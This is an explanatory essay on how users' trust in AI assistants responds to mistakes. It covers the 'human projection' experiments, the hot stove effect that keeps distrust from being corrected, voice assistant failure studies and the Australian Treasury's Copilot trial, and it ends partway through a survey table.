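A fair-minded user should also let a failure on one topic lower her trust on another if the two are likely to share a weakness. Suppose she thinks an assistant is either good at a topic, with 90% of its answers right, or poor at it, with 50% right. She considers the two possibilities equally likely for tax and for pensions, so her trust on each topic starts at 70%. One wrong tax answer should raise her belief that it is poor at tax to 83%, which lowers her trust on tax to 57%.

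Her trust on pensions should depend on *m*, the chance that the assistant is either good at both topics or poor at both. As a share of the fall on tax, the fall on pensions should be

2*m* − 1

After the wrong tax answer, her trust on pensions shouldn't change if *m* is 50%, and should fall as much as her trust on tax if *m* is 100%. The 56% spillover in the betting experiment would be reasonable for someone who thought there was a 78% chance that the AI was equally reliable in both subjects. That belief isn't absurd when the same AI answers two sets of invented questions, although bets are only a rough guide to beliefs.

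With a real assistant, *m* depends on why it failed. If it quoted an old deduction limit because its information was out of date, she has reason to doubt its answers about other figures that change every year, such as passport fees and pension limits. She has much less reason to doubt its answers about tax rules that haven't changed for decades. Her second bad answer never addressed her case, which is a reason to doubt its answers to other questions that depend on personal details, whatever the subject.

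Users can see the topic of a failure more easily than its cause. After a wrong answer about tax, a user may therefore avoid tax questions that the assistant would answer well, but still trust it about passport fees, where the same cause could produce another error.

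## Why do mistakes no person would make do more damage?

In its first bad answer to the tax user, the assistant quoted last year's limit, a mistake a busy accountant might also make. Its second ran to six paragraphs without addressing her case, which hardly any accountant would do. If she judges the assistant as she would a person, the second answer should reduce her trust more, even if both wasted the same amount of her time.

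Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term *human projection* for people's assumption that whatever is hard for a person is also hard for an AI. They give the example of ChatGPT, which passed an MBA course in operations management but could not count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Hardly any person who failed at the counting would pass the course, so a user who saw only that mistake could badly underestimate ChatGPT's chances of passing.

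### One scale of ability

Projection has two parts. First, the user sums up the assistant in a single number, its ability, and expects more ability to bring more success on every task. Exam boards score pupils in much the same way. Second, she ranks tasks by how hard they are for people. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that she thinks a task has for the AI as

*λ* × (difficulty for people) + (1 − *λ*) × (difficulty for the AI)

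where *λ* is the degree of projection. At 0 she sees what the AI really finds difficult, and at 1 she goes entirely by what people find difficult.

Suppose a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be able or weak. An able assistant would fail 2% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and a weak one would fail 20% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones. A failure on an easy task is therefore ten times as likely to come from a weak assistant as from an able one, while a failure on a hard task is only twice as likely to.

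| What she sees | Chance that the assistant is able | Chance that it gets another hard task right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| It fails an easy task | 9% | 24% |
| It fails a hard task | 33% | 33% |
| It gets an easy task right | 55% | 42% |
| It gets a hard task right | 75% | 50% |

When an assistant fails at an easy task, users lower their expectations for hard tasks more than when it fails at a hard one. This would be sensible if the assistant's success rates were close to what users assumed, as a person's probably would be.

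### Predicting ChatGPT's mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux tested these ideas on 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from TIMSS, an international school test. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The adults averaged 67%, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 82%. ChatGPT got around a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of difficulty.

In the prediction experiment, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved various problems, and 222 others estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved them. Participants earned money for accurate estimates. The table gives approximate figures.

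| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, predicted | 90% | 65% |
| ChatGPT, actual | 80% | 80% |
| A person, predicted | 85% | 30% |
| A person, actual | 95% | 21% |

As problems got harder, predictions fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person, so people may have only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT. But they may also have thought that ChatGPT was better at mathematics in general. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, predictions about people fell with difficulty at almost the same rate as predictions about ChatGPT.

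Participants then estimated the chance of success on a hard problem, saw how ChatGPT or the person had done on a different problem, and estimated again. As the theory predicts, failing an easy problem lowered estimates more than failing a hard one, and solving a hard problem raised them more than solving an easy one. Multiplying the published slopes by the average gap in difficulty gives a difference between the two failures of about 5 points for ChatGPT and 11 for a person. The difference between the two successes is about 13 points for ChatGPT and 16 for a person.

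So an easy mistake doesn't seem to have lowered people's opinion of ChatGPT more than their opinion of a person. They judged ChatGPT by a rule that works for other people but didn't fit ChatGPT. The larger effect was also in ChatGPT's favour, which suggests a risk of overreliance. A user who has watched an assistant solve a hard problem may trust it with an easy one that it can't do.

Dreyfuss and Raux suggest why the type of failure mattered less than the type of success. Participants may also have reasoned from similarity. A failed hard problem looked more like the hard problem they were predicting than a failed easy one did, which would partly cancel the extra damage from an easy failure.

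### Why one scale leads to all or nothing

A user who ranks people and AI on a single scale of ability cannot believe that the AI is better than people at hard problems and worse at easy ones. If people solve 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solves 66% of both, the user would do best to give the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to people.

If a user tries the AI on hard problems and sees it solve 66%, she will conclude that it is much more capable than a person. By a standard formula from exam scoring (the logistic model), anyone that good should solve about 96% of the easy problems, so she gives it those too. She then sees it solve only 66% of them. The single level of ability that best fits both results implies success rates of about 90% on easy problems and 42% on hard ones. Both rates are still higher than people's, so she keeps using it for everything.

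Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under full projection, using the AI for only one of the two kinds of task is never a stable choice. Using it for neither is always stable, because a user who never tries the AI sees nothing to contradict her low opinion of it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) supports the assumption behind this argument, reporting that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

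The tax user, however, stopped using the assistant for one topic and kept using it for two others. The theory allows for this if she judges its ability at tax and at recipes on separate scales. Dreyfuss and Raux think people see ability in mathematics as closer to ability in physics than to ability in literature, which would help explain why most random pairs of questions in the survey by Vafa and colleagues had no effect on each other. She could still think in all-or-nothing terms about tax, and after seeing the assistant get a simple question wrong, she may give up on complicated ones that it could have answered.

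### Morgan and the black box

The delegation experiment used the success rates from the example above. Participants worked through 60 problems, half from grade school and half from high school. For each, they chose either a random person or the AI, saw whether their choice had solved it, and earned three cents if it had. At the end, they chose who would handle ten more problems of each kind.

One group of 59 worked with "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its sample answers. The other group, of 58, saw the same AI presented as a "black box", in instructions that didn't mention humans. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the "black box" presentation to reduce projection.

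| Final choice | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |
| AI for easy problems only, or for nothing | 11% | 12% |

Both differences between the groups were statistically significant, but the evidence for the second is weaker. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced full adoption but did not increase the share of best choices. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which problems were harder for people, so they labelled the problems by school level and repeated the experiment with 117 people. The black box increased the share of best choices only in this revised experiment.

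Overusing Morgan also did little harm. Using the AI for everything would solve an average of 13.2 of the final 20 problems, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for using people for everything. Projection may not explain all of the overuse. By the end, participants put Morgan's success rate at 71% on easy problems and 70% on hard ones, so on average they had stopped expecting it to do worse on hard problems. They put people's success rate on easy problems at 72%, so to someone with those beliefs, Morgan and a person would have looked about equally good at them.

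The earlier sample gives more direct evidence that people generalise more from one kind of problem to another when an AI is presented as human-like. Participants who expected Morgan to do 10 points better on easy problems also expected it to do 4.5 points better on hard ones, compared with 1.5 points for the black box. After the 60 problems, these figures had fallen to 2.6 for Morgan and 0.7 for the black box, and the black box figure was no longer distinguishable from zero.

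The experiment can't show which feature of Morgan mattered, because the name, logo, typing and wording all changed together. The phrase "black box" may suggest something unpredictable. It also lowered people's initial expectations, though the difference in full adoption remained after Dreyfuss and Raux accounted for this.

### Useless answers to parents

The third experiment measured what people did afterwards with Dewey, a real chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to one in its database and shows an answer that people have checked. When it makes a mistake, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question.

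Dreyfuss and Raux searched real conversations for pairs of users who had asked the same question in different words and had both received useless answers. In one pair, the users asked which car seat to buy. One got advice on where in the car to install a seat, and the other got advice on brands of baby food. Parents rated both answers at the bottom of a five-point usefulness scale. When asked how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question that way, the typical parent said 13% for the installation answer and 0.5% for the baby food answer.

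The experiment involved 905 other people, nearly all of whom were parents, expecting a child or trying to conceive. Everyone saw three good answers and then two useless ones. For the useless answers, 451 people saw the more reasonable answer from each pair and 454 saw the less reasonable one.

| | Reasonable mistakes | Unreasonable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a link to the chatbot, not to articles | 49% | 39% |
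| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Trust fell in both groups, but the fall was 75% larger after unreasonable mistakes. After just the first useless answer, people who had seen an unreasonable mistake estimated the chatbot's accuracy about 14 points lower than those who had seen a reasonable one.

The percentages who went on to use Dewey correspond to only about 15 people in the first group and about 6 in the second. With one or two more users in the second group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Dreyfuss and Raux identified users by internet address, so they would have missed anyone who tried Dewey later on another connection. The difference in requests for the link is much firmer evidence, although people could request the free link without committing to use Dewey.

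The paired answers also differed slightly in usefulness. Their median ratings matched, but the less reasonable answer had a lower average in all five pairs, by about 0.3 points overall. None of the individual gaps was statistically significant, and the effects on trust and on requests for the link remained when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for usefulness. Some of the damage could still have come from the less reasonable answers being slightly less useful.

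### Do easy mistakes always cost more?

Human factors researchers reported a similar pattern in 2006 in two experiments on target detection. Some participants had an automated aid that made mistakes on easy trials, and others had one that made mistakes only on difficult trials. Those who had seen easy mistakes trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, where they presumably needed it most, and performed worse overall. It made little difference whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms.

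*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) compared three systems for classifying sentences, all 73% accurate. One made its mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult sentences and one on sentences impossible to classify. After 30 examples, participants judged the first to be the least accurate. Projection could explain this, but participants could also have noticed more of the first system's mistakes, because a mistake on a sentence that nobody can classify is hard to recognise.

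A more recent experiment found no clear effect on reliance. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, from three boxes in a row up to seven boxes with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on more diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

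More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). Given the margin of error, errors on simple diagrams could have lowered bids by up to about 3 cents more than errors on complex ones, roughly the effect of two extra errors. The experiment is therefore consistent with a modest effect but not a large one. On a questionnaire, errors on simple diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on complex ones.

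Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters whether a tool's failures match what users expect and how clearly users can see the pattern. They point out that calculators are nothing like people, yet users rely on them without hesitation because everyone knows what they can do. In their experiment, the pattern was easy to see because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and participants got a summary of the results. The diagrams also varied little in difficulty. Most people could draw seven boxes and a fork in a few minutes, so a failure on the "hard" diagrams may have looked almost as strange as a failure on the easy ones. By contrast, about four in five adults failed to solve the hardest mathematics problems.

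### When is an easy mistake good evidence?

The strength of a mistake as evidence that an assistant is poor is

(chance that a poor assistant makes it) ÷ (chance that a good assistant makes it)

If good and poor assistants make a mistake equally often, the user learns nothing from it about which kind she has. But poor accountants presumably get simple addition wrong far more often than good ones, so a client who sees that mistake learns a lot about her accountant.

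Dreyfuss and Raux also gave their problems to two other 2023 models: GPT-4, the more capable OpenAI model, and Bard, Google's chatbot. Their fitted lines imply failure rates on the easiest problems of about 2% for GPT-4, 15% for ChatGPT and 26% for Bard. On problems that nine in ten people get wrong, the rates are about 11%, 24% and 53%. Bard was therefore about 13 times as likely as GPT-4 to fail an easy problem, and about 5 times as likely to fail a hard one. These ratios are rough, because the published slopes are rounded and GPT-4 made very few easy mistakes. Still, someone who didn't know which of the three models she was using would have had good reason to take a mistake on an easy problem more seriously than one on a hard problem.

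Projection was worse at predicting where any one model would fail. Someone who knew she was using ChatGPT and saw it fail an easy problem had no special reason to avoid giving it hard ones. She had more reason to do the easy ones herself, because people did better than ChatGPT on those.

A user may also have good reason to worry about mistakes she can't see. Mistakes in easy answers, which she can check herself, are often her only sign of how many errors the harder answers contain. If ChatGPT got a fifth of the easy problems wrong, a fifth was also a good estimate for the hard ones. A user who assumes that problems hard for people are also harder for ChatGPT would expect it to get many more of the hard ones wrong.

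Most users know little about how an AI works, so it is natural for them to guess at first that tasks people find hard will also be hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that this projection is irrational. Learning about each kind of task separately would be more accurate in the end, but it would take longer, and the user might miss out on useful help in the meantime.

Better models change the answer in some areas but not in others. GPT-4 solved about 95% of the mathematics problems, so it would have been right to give it all of them, and all-or-nothing thinking would not have hurt a user. When Dreyfuss and Raux extend their theory to AI that improves over time, they find that projection first delays adoption and then leads people to use AI even for tasks that humans still do better.

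If the best models stop making easy mistakes and weaker ones don't, an easy mistake will become stronger evidence of a weak model. But good and poor models share some blind spots. In the July 2026 test of visual problems, which included counting faces, all six leading models did far worse than people. A user who saw one of those models miscount had good reason to count the faces herself, but little reason to expect a rival to do better or to think less of the first model's code.

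## Why can distrust outlast the fault that caused it?

In most laboratory studies of trust, participants keep seeing the machine's answers whether or not they rely on them, so their trust can recover. The tax user has stopped asking about tax, so if the company corrects its tax information next week, she will not see the better answers and her opinion will not change.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. The effect can arise without emotion or carelessness, because people repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't. Someone who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but someone who underrates it stops choosing it and doesn't learn that it is better than they thought. Denrell (2005),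 in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, applies the same reasoning to first impressions of people. We see less of those we dislike, so our bad impressions are more stable than our good ones.

Suppose an assistant gets 80% of questions right on some topic. Its users notice every error, and they drop the topic if at least two of their first three answers are wrong. The chance of that is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

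About 10% of users therefore give up on a topic where the assistant is right 80% of the time. If each user's trust equals the success rate she has seen, the averages are as follows.

| Users | Share | Trust after three answers | Trust in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep asking | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Drop the topic | 10% | 31% | 31% |
| Everyone | 100% | 80% | 75% |

After three answers, users' estimates of the assistant's accuracy are right on average. Further use then lowers the optimists' estimates to the true figure of 80%, but nothing corrects the pessimists' estimates, so the average ends up too low.

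People use an assistant for many topics, and each one could start badly. With ten topics at 80% reliability, about 67% of users would drop at least one. At 95% reliability, 0.7% would drop a given topic and 7% would drop at least one. Cutting the error rate to a quarter thus makes undeserved departures from a given topic about 14 times rarer. Users are also less likely to leave if they miss some of the errors. If they noticed only half the mistakes of the 80% assistant, fewer than 3% would drop a given topic.

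The three-answer rule is invented, but people do seem to decide quickly. In *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, participants needed far fewer paintings to form an opinion than they had expected. Sanbonmatsu (2022) cites evidence that people also stop gathering information sooner when what they have learned is negative, because they consider it more telling.

### If errors cluster

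These figures assume that errors are independent, which they often aren't. In the tax tests by Han and colleagues, for example, mistakes were concentrated in some of the returns. Suppose half the users ask simple questions, which the assistant gets right 95% of the time, and the other half ask harder ones, which it gets right 65% of the time. It is still right 80% of the time overall, but 14% of users now drop the topic instead of 10%. Nearly all of those who drop it are in the second group, and they have better reason to, because the assistant is worse at answering their questions.

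If the same people ask the harder questions on all ten topics, 52% of users drop at least one topic, compared with 67% under independence. But the average number of topics dropped per user rises from 1.0 to 1.4, so fewer users drop more topics in total. In the extreme case where a user's first three answers on a topic are either all right or all wrong, 20% of users would drop that topic.

### Asking less often

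A user who distrusts an assistant on tax may still ask it a tax question now and then. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that such occasional questions weaken the bias without removing it. In one example, an option's results average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner sees two results, then ten more if those two averaged above zero, or one more if they averaged below. The learner's estimate is the plain average of all the results seen. Across learners, these estimates average −0.14, and 59% are below zero.

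Distrust can outlast the fault because a user who has had bad results may use the assistant less, and so see too few new results to dilute the early ones. If a user's first two results average +1 and the next ten each score 0, the overall average falls to about 0.17. If the first two average −1 and the user tries the assistant only once more, a score of 0 raises the average only to about −0.67.

Denrell proves that perfectly rational learners, who allow for the size of their sample, are right on average, but that most of them still end up a little too pessimistic in a standard case (normally distributed payoffs and starting beliefs), while a minority are too optimistic by a larger amount. The bias in plain averages disappears with enough further results, but that could take a very long time for a user who asks about tax twice a year.

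More patience at the start would help, but Denrell and March point out that patient people also stay longer with options that are truly bad. Suppose users waited for six answers and left only if at least four were wrong. Then 1.7% would abandon the assistant that is right 80% of the time. If the assistant were right only 40% of the time, 54% would leave, compared with 65% under the three-answer rule, and those who left would have received twice as many answers first.

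### Beans that nobody tries again

*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) reports the effect in a computer game about beans. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good one added 10 units of energy, and eating a bad one took away 10. Players saw each of 36 beans three times and learned whether a bean was good or bad only if they ate it. In the first experiment, 88 students later classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones.

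In the second experiment, with 208 students, half the players also saw what each bean they refused would have done. They learned the good and bad beans equally well, while the other players again did worse on the good ones. This counts against the explanation that bad experiences are simply more memorable. Fazio and colleagues also describe a simple neural network that learned only from the beans it accepted. It correctly classified nearly all the bad beans but only 70% of the good ones, though it presumably had no emotional reaction to either.

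In the last experiment, 75 students first read a note, supposedly from an earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. Some notes were false. Players falsely told that these beans were good tried them, and by the fourth encounter they avoided them as often as players who had been correctly warned. Players falsely told that the beans were bad mostly avoided them for the whole game, and at the end they classified those beans far less accurately than any other group.

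Players also showed a separate bias, tending to classify a new bean as bad if it was equally similar to a known good bean and a known bad one, even when they had received feedback on every earlier bean. If people judge assistants the same way, a user considering an untried topic would give more weight to a similar past failure than to an equally similar past success.

One more try is enough to judge a bean, because a bean always does the same thing, but it isn't enough to judge an assistant. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, one in five returning users will get a wrong answer to their first question back.

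### Do undeserved good impressions really get corrected?

Players in the bean game correct an undeserved good opinion of a bean because every bad bean visibly lowers their energy. Many of an assistant's errors are invisible, and Jones and colleagues note that some questions, such as historical, interpersonal and political ones, may never have a decisive answer. Further use can't correct a user's high opinion of the assistant if she never learns which answers were wrong. On such topics, undeserved trust can last among users who stayed, just as undeserved distrust can among those who left.

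Visible losses may not be enough to correct a mistaken belief either. *Confidence Freeze* (2026) reports that participants who had succeeded often at the start of a task were less inclined to switch after a run of losses. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and the experiment was not about assistants, but it suggests that early success can delay the correction.

### What users remember

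Months may pass between tax questions, so the user's decision depends on what she remembers. People tend to give rare events too much weight when they estimate an average from memory, but not when they keep a running tally. A mostly reliable assistant rarely fails, so a user looking back may give its failures too much weight and rate it lower than she would have at the time. With a poor assistant, she would give too much weight to the rare successes.

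Daniel Kahneman and colleagues found in the 1990s that people judge a past episode largely by its most intense moment and its ending. A user who chooses to drop a topic after a failure makes that failure the ending of her experience with the topic. It is less clear whether the finding extends from single episodes to months of scattered questions.

The evidence that bad first impressions last is mixed. Scientific American's *Bad First Impressions Are Not Set in Stone* describes studies that carefully balanced good and bad behaviour, in which people changed their minds more readily about someone who had seemed nasty than about someone who had seemed nice. In *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*, competent and incompetent acts had similar effects on how competent a person seemed. These findings are compatible with the hot stove effect because the researchers kept supplying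 information about the person, whereas a user who has stopped asking the assistant about a topic receives none. Her bad impression could therefore last for years even if new evidence would change it quite easily.

Denrell and March find that the bias shrinks when people recall their experience less reliably, so forgetting should help the assistant. In the running estimate, a user started at *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, and two tax failures put her below 60%, where she stops asking. Once half the weight of those failures has faded, her estimate is back to 67%, and she might ask again next spring. She would do the same if the assistant were still bad at tax, so forgetting also makes people lose some warnings they needed. It may not help at all if she forgets the two answers but remembers the conclusion, "it's no good at tax". This is all inference, since none of these memory findings comes from people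 using AI assistants.

### When the assistant changes and the belief doesn't

Lasting distrust can begin with an accurate belief as well as with bad luck. Suppose an assistant got 40% of tax questions wrong last spring and a new model gets 5% wrong. A user who left last spring judged the assistant correctly, but that judgment is now out of date. Potts and Sudhof found large improvements when they gave old requests to newer models.

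People may not notice that they are using a new model. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs with the help of face recognition. Each person did eight searches, each using a randomly chosen model, either one from 2017 or a much better one from 2021. The old model returned 378 candidates on average and the new one 20. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous search.

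Participants were right about whether the model had changed 49% of the time, about what guessing would give. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of those where it hadn't. Yet they rated the new model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using. People seem able to notice better results without concluding that the system is different. Nearly every search used a new photograph, so participants could mistake an easy photograph for a sign of a better model. Users of an assistant seldom ask the same question twice, so they could make the same mistake with an easy question.

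*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for changes that users can't see into. It describes how joint performance drops after an update and then returns to its old level as users gradually correct their mental models. That recovery depends on continued use. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites evidence that users often make the opposite error and keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse.

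Even a careful developer might not think to look for users who have left. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) defines an update as compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right wherever she trusted the AI and the old version was right. This protects people from new errors on topics where they trust the AI. An update that fixes every tax error and changes nothing else meets the definition, but a user who distrusts the assistant on tax gets no benefit from it.

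### How much of this has anyone tested with AI?

There is direct evidence for the beginning of the process. People bid less for Anthis and colleagues' diagram tool as its errors increased, and unreasonable mistakes by a parenting chatbot made people less likely to ask for its link. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people changed their estimates on 11% of tasks that came just after an AI recommendation they apparently considered plainly wrong, compared with 22% of other tasks. However, most of these cases involved people who rarely changed their estimates anyway. After adjustment for that, the differences were tiny, and only one of three measures remained statistically significant.

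The central step in this explanation is that people keep an undeserved low opinion because they have stopped looking. The evidence for it comes from experiments with beans, research on impressions of other people, and mathematics, rather than from studies of AI assistants. The students in the no-feedback experiment of Jones and colleagues lacked outside information, but they couldn't stop dealing with the advisor. The evidence that people fail to recognise updates comes from work on face recognition. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could wait until users stopped asking the assistant about a topic, show half of them its later answers alongside the correct ones, and see whose trust recovered.

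### What gets people to try again?

Sometimes people are forced to try an alternative. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) studied a February 2014 strike that closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for some or all of two days. They used travel-card records to track regular commuters, including 6,946 who had made the same morning journey on every working day in the sample before the strike. Among these 6,946, those who had changed route during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the rest to be using a different route from before the strike a week after service returned to normal.

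Their old route was open again, so they presumably preferred the new one, which they could have tried at any time. The estimate of 5.4 points may be too high, because people who changed route during the strike may have been more flexible to begin with. Other ways of identifying who was affected by the strike gave estimates of 1.2 to 2.8 points. Most commuters went back to their old route, and many had probably been right about it.

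A midnight deadline with nobody to call could make the tax user try the assistant again, just as the strike made commuters try other routes. An employer who requires everyone to use the assistant could have the same effect. Denrell likewise expects bad impressions to change more often among people who can't avoid each other. Seeing answers they didn't ask for might be enough to change users' minds. People deciding whether to trust strangers become less cynical when they also learn how the strangers they turned down would have behaved. A search engine that puts an AI answer above its links gives sceptics similar feedback, provided they can tell whether the answer is right.

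A user who has left can still hear about the assistant from other people, but what they hear is often biased too. Ames (2005), in *When the Dirt Sticks*, found that people disproportionately pass on negative information, so second-hand impressions were worse even when the first-hand ones had been good. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a collective hot stove effect in ratings, in which bad reviews keep away customers who might have written better ones. The most useful news would come from someone who still asks the assistant about tax, or from the company. According to research cited in *Assessing Policy Updates*, even a bare notice that the model has changed can help repair trust after a failure.

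People also retry more often when they have less to lose. In another version of the bean game, some players gained 10 points for a good bean and lost 2 for a bad one, so a bean was worth trying if it had more than a 17% chance of being good. Others gained 2 or lost 10, and needed a chance above 83%. The first group tried 73% of the beans they met, compared with 63% for the second, and had a smaller gap between what they learned about bad beans and about good ones.

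A retry can be worthwhile even for a user who expects it to fail, because she may learn something she can use many times. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant is now good at a topic, and that she could find out with $5 worth of effort. If a good assistant would save her $2 on each of the next 40 questions, the retry is worth $16 on average, which is more than the effort. If she has only three such questions a year and looks only a year ahead, it is worth $1.20, which is less. It would therefore be sensible for her to test the assistant again on spreadsheet formulas, if she needs them often, but not on tax, if she rarely asks about it, even if her distrust there is out of date.

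## Do users give up the task or the whole assistant?

The tax user stopped asking about one topic but kept the app. Laboratory studies can't show how common that is, because participants can't uninstall the assistant and sessions usually last no more than an hour or so. Researchers have to study assistants that people use at home or at work instead. Some of the earliest such studies were about voice assistants.

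### Back to setting reminders

For *Like Having a Really bad PA* (2016), Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 regular users of voice assistants, most of whom used Apple's Siri, in late 2014 and early 2015. Most said they had made up their minds about the assistant after it failed at an important task two to six times. This is close to the earlier running estimate, in which an unbiased user stopped after two or four failures, depending on how much experience she started with. The match is only loose because the interviewees were counting from memory.

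Users who gave up on harder tasks often kept the assistant for very simple ones, such as setting reminders. One user, Allan, had tried several times to book cinema tickets through Siri. He stopped trying and used it only for tasks where he expected a fairly reliable result. Another user, Sarah, had "by and large" given up on Siri. She had tried it while driving and while looking after her children, and each time had to stop what she was doing and type instead.

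People also avoided some tasks because a failure would be embarrassing. Phone calls were the task they most often refused to give the assistant, because it might call the wrong person. One interviewee said she would never risk it. A user like her could drop a task, or never try it, without experiencing a single failure.

Users who knew more about the technology expected less of it and were more likely to try again with different words. Those who knew less expected more at first, and after a failure they tended to assume the assistant couldn't learn. A clear need also made people more patient. Andy, who advised people with health problems on technology, had bought his phone specifically to find uses for Siri with his clients, and he forgave errors that put others off.

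Everyone in the study considered themselves a regular user, so it would have missed nearly everyone who had stopped using the assistant. A 2019 study did find that failures led some people to abandon voice assistants altogether.

### Which voice failures do the most damage?

Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) ran a larger study, *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*. They collected 199 real failures from 107 users and sorted them into 12 kinds. They then showed 268 other users one example of each kind and asked them to imagine that an assistant they had used before had made the mistake. After each example, respondents rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the assistant could generally respond accurately to commands.

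| What the assistant did | Average confidence in its ability |
|---|---|
| Kept listening after the user had finished | 38.5 |
| Didn't respond when called | 41.2 |
| Misheard the words | 42.3 |
| Took the request to mean something else | 42.4 |
| Heard the request but did nothing | 43.2 |
| Gave wrong information | 44.0 |
| Couldn't interpret the request | 45.3 |
| Stopped listening too early | 48.7 |
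| Couldn't hear over background noise | 49.2 |
| Responded too late | 49.3 |
| Woke up when nobody had called it | 57.9 |
| Chose the wrong meaning of an ambiguous request | 62.6 |

Respondents gave no rating before reading about a failure, so the table ranks the failures but doesn't show how much each one reduced trust. Small differences between scores mean little. For example, the scores for mishearing a request and for doing nothing were not significantly different from the score for giving wrong information.

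Baughan and colleagues think the most damaging failures did so much harm because they wasted the user's time. One user asked the assistant to turn off the lights, but it kept listening for so long that the user got up and did it. Ambiguous requests did the least damage, apparently because people could see what had gone wrong and often blamed themselves. One user asked how old Johnny Walker was, meaning a fighter, and the assistant said when the whisky company was founded. The tax user might also have been more forgiving of the six paragraphs that missed her case if she had thought her question was unclear.

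Wrong information scored worst on a different question, which asked how confident people were that the assistant would not harm its user. The average was 53.6. But the respondents knew the information was wrong because the researchers had told them. In one of the real cases, the assistant gave the wrong closing time for a restaurant, and the user discovered the error only after driving there. A user who had stayed at home would have had no reason to think less of the assistant.

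### Dropping a task for a while

Baughan and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about failures they remembered. Many had stopped using the assistant for the task that went wrong, kept using it for others, and later tried the failed task again. After the assistant misheard a contact's name, one participant found the contact manually the next couple of times. Then, while walking to the car with keys in one hand, they decided to try the assistant again.

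People sometimes gave up much less than a whole task. One participant who couldn't get the assistant to find a particular sweater did more of the searching themselves, but still used the assistant to shop for groceries. Another, who had to spell out the name of the band 100 gecs, still considered the assistant "a very good music player" and was wary only of musicians whose names it might not recognise. These users seem to have had specific mental models of the assistant, at least about failures whose causes they could guess.

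Participants usually retried after a failure, but those who had tried a second language without success stopped using the assistant in that language. One had never managed to get it to play a song in another language, and concluded that it had "no ability" to understand them speaking one. The participant with the misheard contact may have kept trying because earlier successes let them treat the failure as a lapse. Someone whose request has never worked has no such reason to try again. As the hot stove effect predicts, someone who stops trying also won't notice if the assistant later learns the language.

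The interviews may make returning look more common than it is, because all 12 participants still used a voice assistant at least weekly, and eight used one every day. Participants also relied on memory, which was evidently incomplete. None mentioned an assistant failing to respond when called, although this was the second most common failure in the collection of 199 and the second most damaging in the survey.

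### Fourteen weeks at the Australian Treasury

People at work have deadlines, colleagues and an employer who may have paid for the assistant. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) covers 218 staff who volunteered to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Teams, for 14 weeks in 2024.

Participants in the Treasury's Copilot trial found it less useful than they had hoped. Before the trial, most expected it to help with at least some of their work. Afterwards, 59% said it had made them more effective at no more than a quarter of their weekly workload. Nobody felt negative about using Copilot at the Treasury beforehand, but 21% did by the end. These figures come from the 100 people who could be matched across both surveys.

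They also used it less than the Treasury had expected. In the final survey, 22% said they had used it at least four or five times a week, and 61% at least twice a week. Only 2% said they had never used it, but that figure excludes people who tried it and stopped. The evaluators reported that some staff were discouraged by its performance and gave up.

Short surveys during the trial give some idea of when use declined. From the second survey to the fifth, a growing share of people had used Copilot less than once a week or not at all. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

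| Survey | Respondents | Share using it less than weekly | Number using it less than weekly | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 131 | 24% | 31 | 100 |
| Third | 79 | 29% | 23 | 56 |
| Fourth | 61 | 38% | 23 | 38 |
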